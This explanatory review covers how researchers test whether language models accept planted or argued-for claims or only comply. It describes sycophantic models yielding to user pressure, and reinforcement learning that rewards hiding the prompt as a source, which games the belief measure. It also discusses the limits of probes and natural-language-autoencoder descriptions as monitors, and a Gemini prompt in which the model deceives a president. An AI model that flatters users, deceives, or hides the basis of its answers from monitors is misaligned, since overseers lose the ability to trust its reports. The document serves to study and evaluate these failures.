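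Resistance to pushback improved less. In this test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The new model kept the false fact more often than the original model, but less often than models that Sutradhar and Roger had fine-tuned on that one fact. Training on thousands of other facts had taught it to use whatever was in the tag, but had not made any particular fact as resistant to challenge.

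The scoring rule treats citing the prompt as a sign of disbelief, which seems too strict. Someone who says "according to the forecast, it will rain" may well believe it. For events after the training cutoff, the prompt was the model's only source, so citing it was accurate, yet those replies counted as failures. The rule makes a large difference for Qwen3.6 27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed the false fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time did it follow the fact without citing the prompt.

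Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the models with a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared as the model produced its answer. In the original model, a false fact in the tag raised these words well above their normal level. In the newly trained model, it raised them no more than a true fact did.

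This makes it less likely that the model was privately rejecting what it wrote, but it is weaker evidence that the model believed what it wrote. The same false statements produced more falsity words outside the tag than inside it, so the training may have taught the model not to check what the tag contains. The reading would be low whether the model had accepted a claim or had only stopped checking it.

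### Training against the measure

The trained model still sometimes wrote phrases like "the provided facts state that" before using a fact. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a reward. The model earned the reward when it acted on the false fact without ever naming the prompt as its source. After this stage, the belief rate on claims from public datasets was at least 0.74 in all three models tested, up from about 0.55 in two of them.

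But the reward was almost the same as the measure. To see why this matters, suppose that 100 replies follow a false fact, 40 because the model believes it and 60 because it is complying with the prompt. Suppose also that 10% of the replies based on belief cite the prompt, compared with 90% of those based on compliance.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from belief that don't cite the prompt | 36 | 40 |
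| Replies from compliance that don't cite the prompt | 6 | 60 |
| Measured belief rate | 42% | 100% |
| Share of those replies that reflect belief | 86% | 40% |

In this example the training only stops the model from citing the prompt. The number of replies that reflect belief stays at 40, but the measured rate more than doubles. Not citing the prompt had been a good sign of belief, but after training it no longer helps to identify which replies reflect belief.

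Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this may have happened in their experiment. The other tests don't settle whether it did, because reinforcement learning made the model more resistant to pushback but slightly worse at keeping the fact when a question assumed the truth, and deeper belief should have improved both. The Jacobian lens remains more trustworthy because the reward didn't depend on it. If Sutradhar and Roger had also rewarded the model for low falsity readings, they would have lost that check too.

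Companies that train models to be less sycophantic face the same difficulty. If a developer rewards a model for keeping its reported confidence steady while a user argues, steady reports after training will show that the training worked, but they will no longer be good evidence that the argument had no effect.

### What a probe can mistake for belief

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of examples it trains on. If true statements also tend to be more familiar, or more likely to agree with the user, the probe may learn familiarity or agreement instead of truth. In one model, for instance, Tran's frozen probe followed whichever answer the model kept.

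One check is whether the probe beats a program that sees only the text. Duszenko (2026) ran this check on four small reasoning models in *Sycophantic Anchors*. Each conversation built up personal pressure before the user asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. In one, the user said their grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, then suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about the edges of tectonic plates. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually got right without the pressure.

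To find the sentences in the model's reasoning that committed it to the user's answer, Duszenko had it finish the reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct from before the sentence − share correct from after it

If 16 of the 20 completions that start before a sentence are correct, and 5 of the 20 that start after it are, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A large positive value marks a "sycophantic anchor", and a large negative value marks a sentence that committed the model to the correct answer. In the tsunami conversation, the anchor was the sentence where the model cited the village's fate as a reason for leaning towards tidal waves. At that sentence, the log-odds of the correct answer over the suggested one fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

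Duszenko then compared probes trained on the activations with a classifier that used only the words of each sentence. The table gives their accuracy at an importance threshold of 0.2.

| Model | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe clearly outperformed the word-based classifier in the Llama model, the two performed similarly in both Qwen models, and the classifier did better in Falcon. Duszenko concludes that Llama's sycophancy involves an internal change that the text doesn't show. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the classifier only weighed which words appeared, while the activations also reflect what the sentence means. The probe may have done better by detecting meaning that was already in the text. Comparing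 the probe with another language model that reads the reasoning would be a harder test.

Duszenko suggests that the signal in Falcon is in parts of the model's unusual architecture that the probes didn't reach. That is possible, but the paper is inconsistent. It names layer 34 as the best place to probe Falcon and later says that probes there did no better than chance. A researcher with only Falcon's results would have had no reason to prefer the probe to reading what the model wrote.

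Duszenko also used the activations to predict the log-odds between the two answers, and the predictions accounted for 48% to 74% of the variation in the log-odds. These predictions are useful for monitoring a model as it reasons, but they aren't independent support for the log-odds, because the model computes its logits from the same activations.

### Descriptions in plain English

A probe tests for one thing, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers described in 2026, are more open-ended. One model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second model produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this reward is calculated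 by comparing lists of numbers, without checking whether the description is true.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether such descriptions reveal that pressure has changed a model's answer. Sood asked two open models opinion questions with and without pressure, such as a user's stated preference, and counted an answer as swayed if it moved to the option the pressure favoured. Sood then used a simple word-based classifier to make predictions from the descriptions. Its AUROC was 0.814 for the direction of the pressure and 0.992 for the answer the model gave, but only 0.601 for whether the pressure had changed the answer.

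Knowing the answer alone gave 0.616, so the description added nothing on the last question. The activations did contain at least some of the information, since a probe on the same activations reached 0.683. When the pressure was a claim about what most people had chosen, the probe reached 0.859 and the descriptions 0.577. Sood also found that adding a true sentence about whether the pressure had worked helped the second model rebuild the activation no more than adding a false one, so training had given the first model no reason to mention whether the pressure had worked.

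In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) reports the same gap for hints in multiple-choice questions. A probe could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The descriptions were also unreliable about simpler details. A language model reading them could usually tell which conversation they came from, but it was much worse at telling a true account of that conversation from versions with one or two details changed. Compared with an unrelated description, the correct one gave only 12% of the possible improvement in score for Qwen2.5 7B and 26% for Gemma 3 12B, while the conversation itself gave almost all of it. A fluent description of a model's internal state after an argument is therefore poor evidence of how the argument affected the model.

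### The missing answer key

Sood could score the probes and descriptions against a known answer, because running the model with and without the pressure shows whether the pressure changed its output. There is no comparable test for whether the model came to believe the new answer or only gave it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this problem for programs meant to detect when a model is deceiving people. To test such a program, researchers need examples in which they know the model is saying something it believes is false. They usually ask the model what it believes in a neutral context, then assume it still believes this in the context where it says the opposite.

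Two of their examples show that that assumption is shaky. In the first, a prompt casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini assured the president that all was well, but it added stage directions about its own posture, which suggests that it took the prompt for fiction. Telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always restored its usual identity after prompts of this kind. In the second example, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of the role, although less so if the prompt had said "pretend". Smith and colleagues think the second prompt may really have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a researcher who labelled its answers as lies to train a lie detector would be mislabelling honest statements.

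Every measure of persuasion has to be checked against another measure, which itself needs checking. Testing whether P(True) or a probe can distinguish acceptance from compliance, for example, requires conversations that some other measure has already sorted into the two. Planting facts by fine-tuning doesn't avoid this problem, because researchers know what they put into the training documents but not what the model learned from them. Smith and colleagues suspect that in some cases there may be no definite fact about what a current model believes.

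Different kinds of tests can support one another even if none of them is the standard for judging the rest, an idea known as convergent validity. Suppose that a model that has accepted a view is three times as likely to pass each of three tests as one that is only complying, and that we start by treating the two cases as equally likely. If the tests' errors are independent, passing all three makes the odds of acceptance 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the tests all make the same errors, the second and third add no information, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

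Nobody can measure the figure of three directly without the missing answer key, but it may be possible to estimate it. Medical statisticians estimate the error rates of tests for diseases that have no perfect test, using only how often the results agree. They need at least three tests with independent errors, which is hard to arrange with language models. Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality and robustness all relied on a language model as judge, and Sutradhar and Roger reused many of the same tests. Such judges can miss a lot. When Sood planted the same unusual word in every description from a swayed answer and in none of the others, the judge, choosing between two descriptions at a time, picked the swayed one only 43.0% of the time for one model and 70.5% for the other.

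Statistical agreement would also show only that the results share an underlying factor. Calling that factor belief would require further argument, except on the interpretationist view that believing something just is behaving in the pattern that the belief predicts.

Disagreement between the tests is also informative. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Reporting both results is more useful than giving a single yes or no about belief, because together they help predict what the model will do next.

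None of these studies ran the full set of tests on a model that had just been argued out of an answer. In such a study, the robustness test would itself be a second argument. A model that yielded to the first argument may yield to the second simply because it yields to any challenge, in which case the test would not measure how deeply it had accepted the new view. The researcher would also have to challenge equally firm answers that nobody had argued about and see whether the model abandons those just as easily.
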